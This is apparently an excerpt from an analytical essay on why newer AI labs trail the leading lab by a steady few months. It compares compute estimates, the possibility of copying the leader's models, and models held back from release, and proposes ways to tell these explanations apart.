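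### Why has the lag been so steady?

If two isolated labs have equal and growing resources, the leader's lead in time should shrink. As both get more chips and staff, they move faster along the same path, so the laggard needs less time to cover the distance between them. Something else must be keeping the lag at a few months.

Unequal resources are one possible cause of a gap between labs. Suppose each lab's resources triple every year and the leader always has 44 percent more than the laggard. The laggard then reaches the leader's present resources four months later. If θ is below 1, the laggard also ends up four months behind in capability and stays there.

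But the actual differences in computing power look much larger than that. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computing power to train Kimi K2.5 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. With resources tripling each year, an elevenfold difference should put Moonshot more than two years behind, but its model came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower.

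Leaks between labs are the obvious explanation, because a laggard that copies the leader's releases from a few months earlier would also show a steady lag, with far fewer chips. But Moonshot may instead have found more efficient methods. The computing power used for a final training run is also a poor measure of a lab's total research spending, and if a lab trains on another's outputs, the estimate leaves out the computing power that produced them.

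Public scores can't distinguish between these explanations, since each predicts roughly the same steady lag. They also leave out unreleased models, and Raschka points out that leading labs may have reached their scores earlier with private models. If leaders have started holding models back for longer, the true gap could have widened while the public gap stayed the same.

Access restrictions might be a better test. If a leader stopped selling its best models or hid more of their reasoning, a laggard that relied on copying should fall further behind within months, while one that relied on its own research should hardly be affected. Labs could also publish when they first had each model working internally and how they divided their chips between customers and research.

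The steady lag is evidence against the claim that automation has already given one lab a runaway lead. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen at an exponent above 1, because the research loop probably hasn't been that strong yet.
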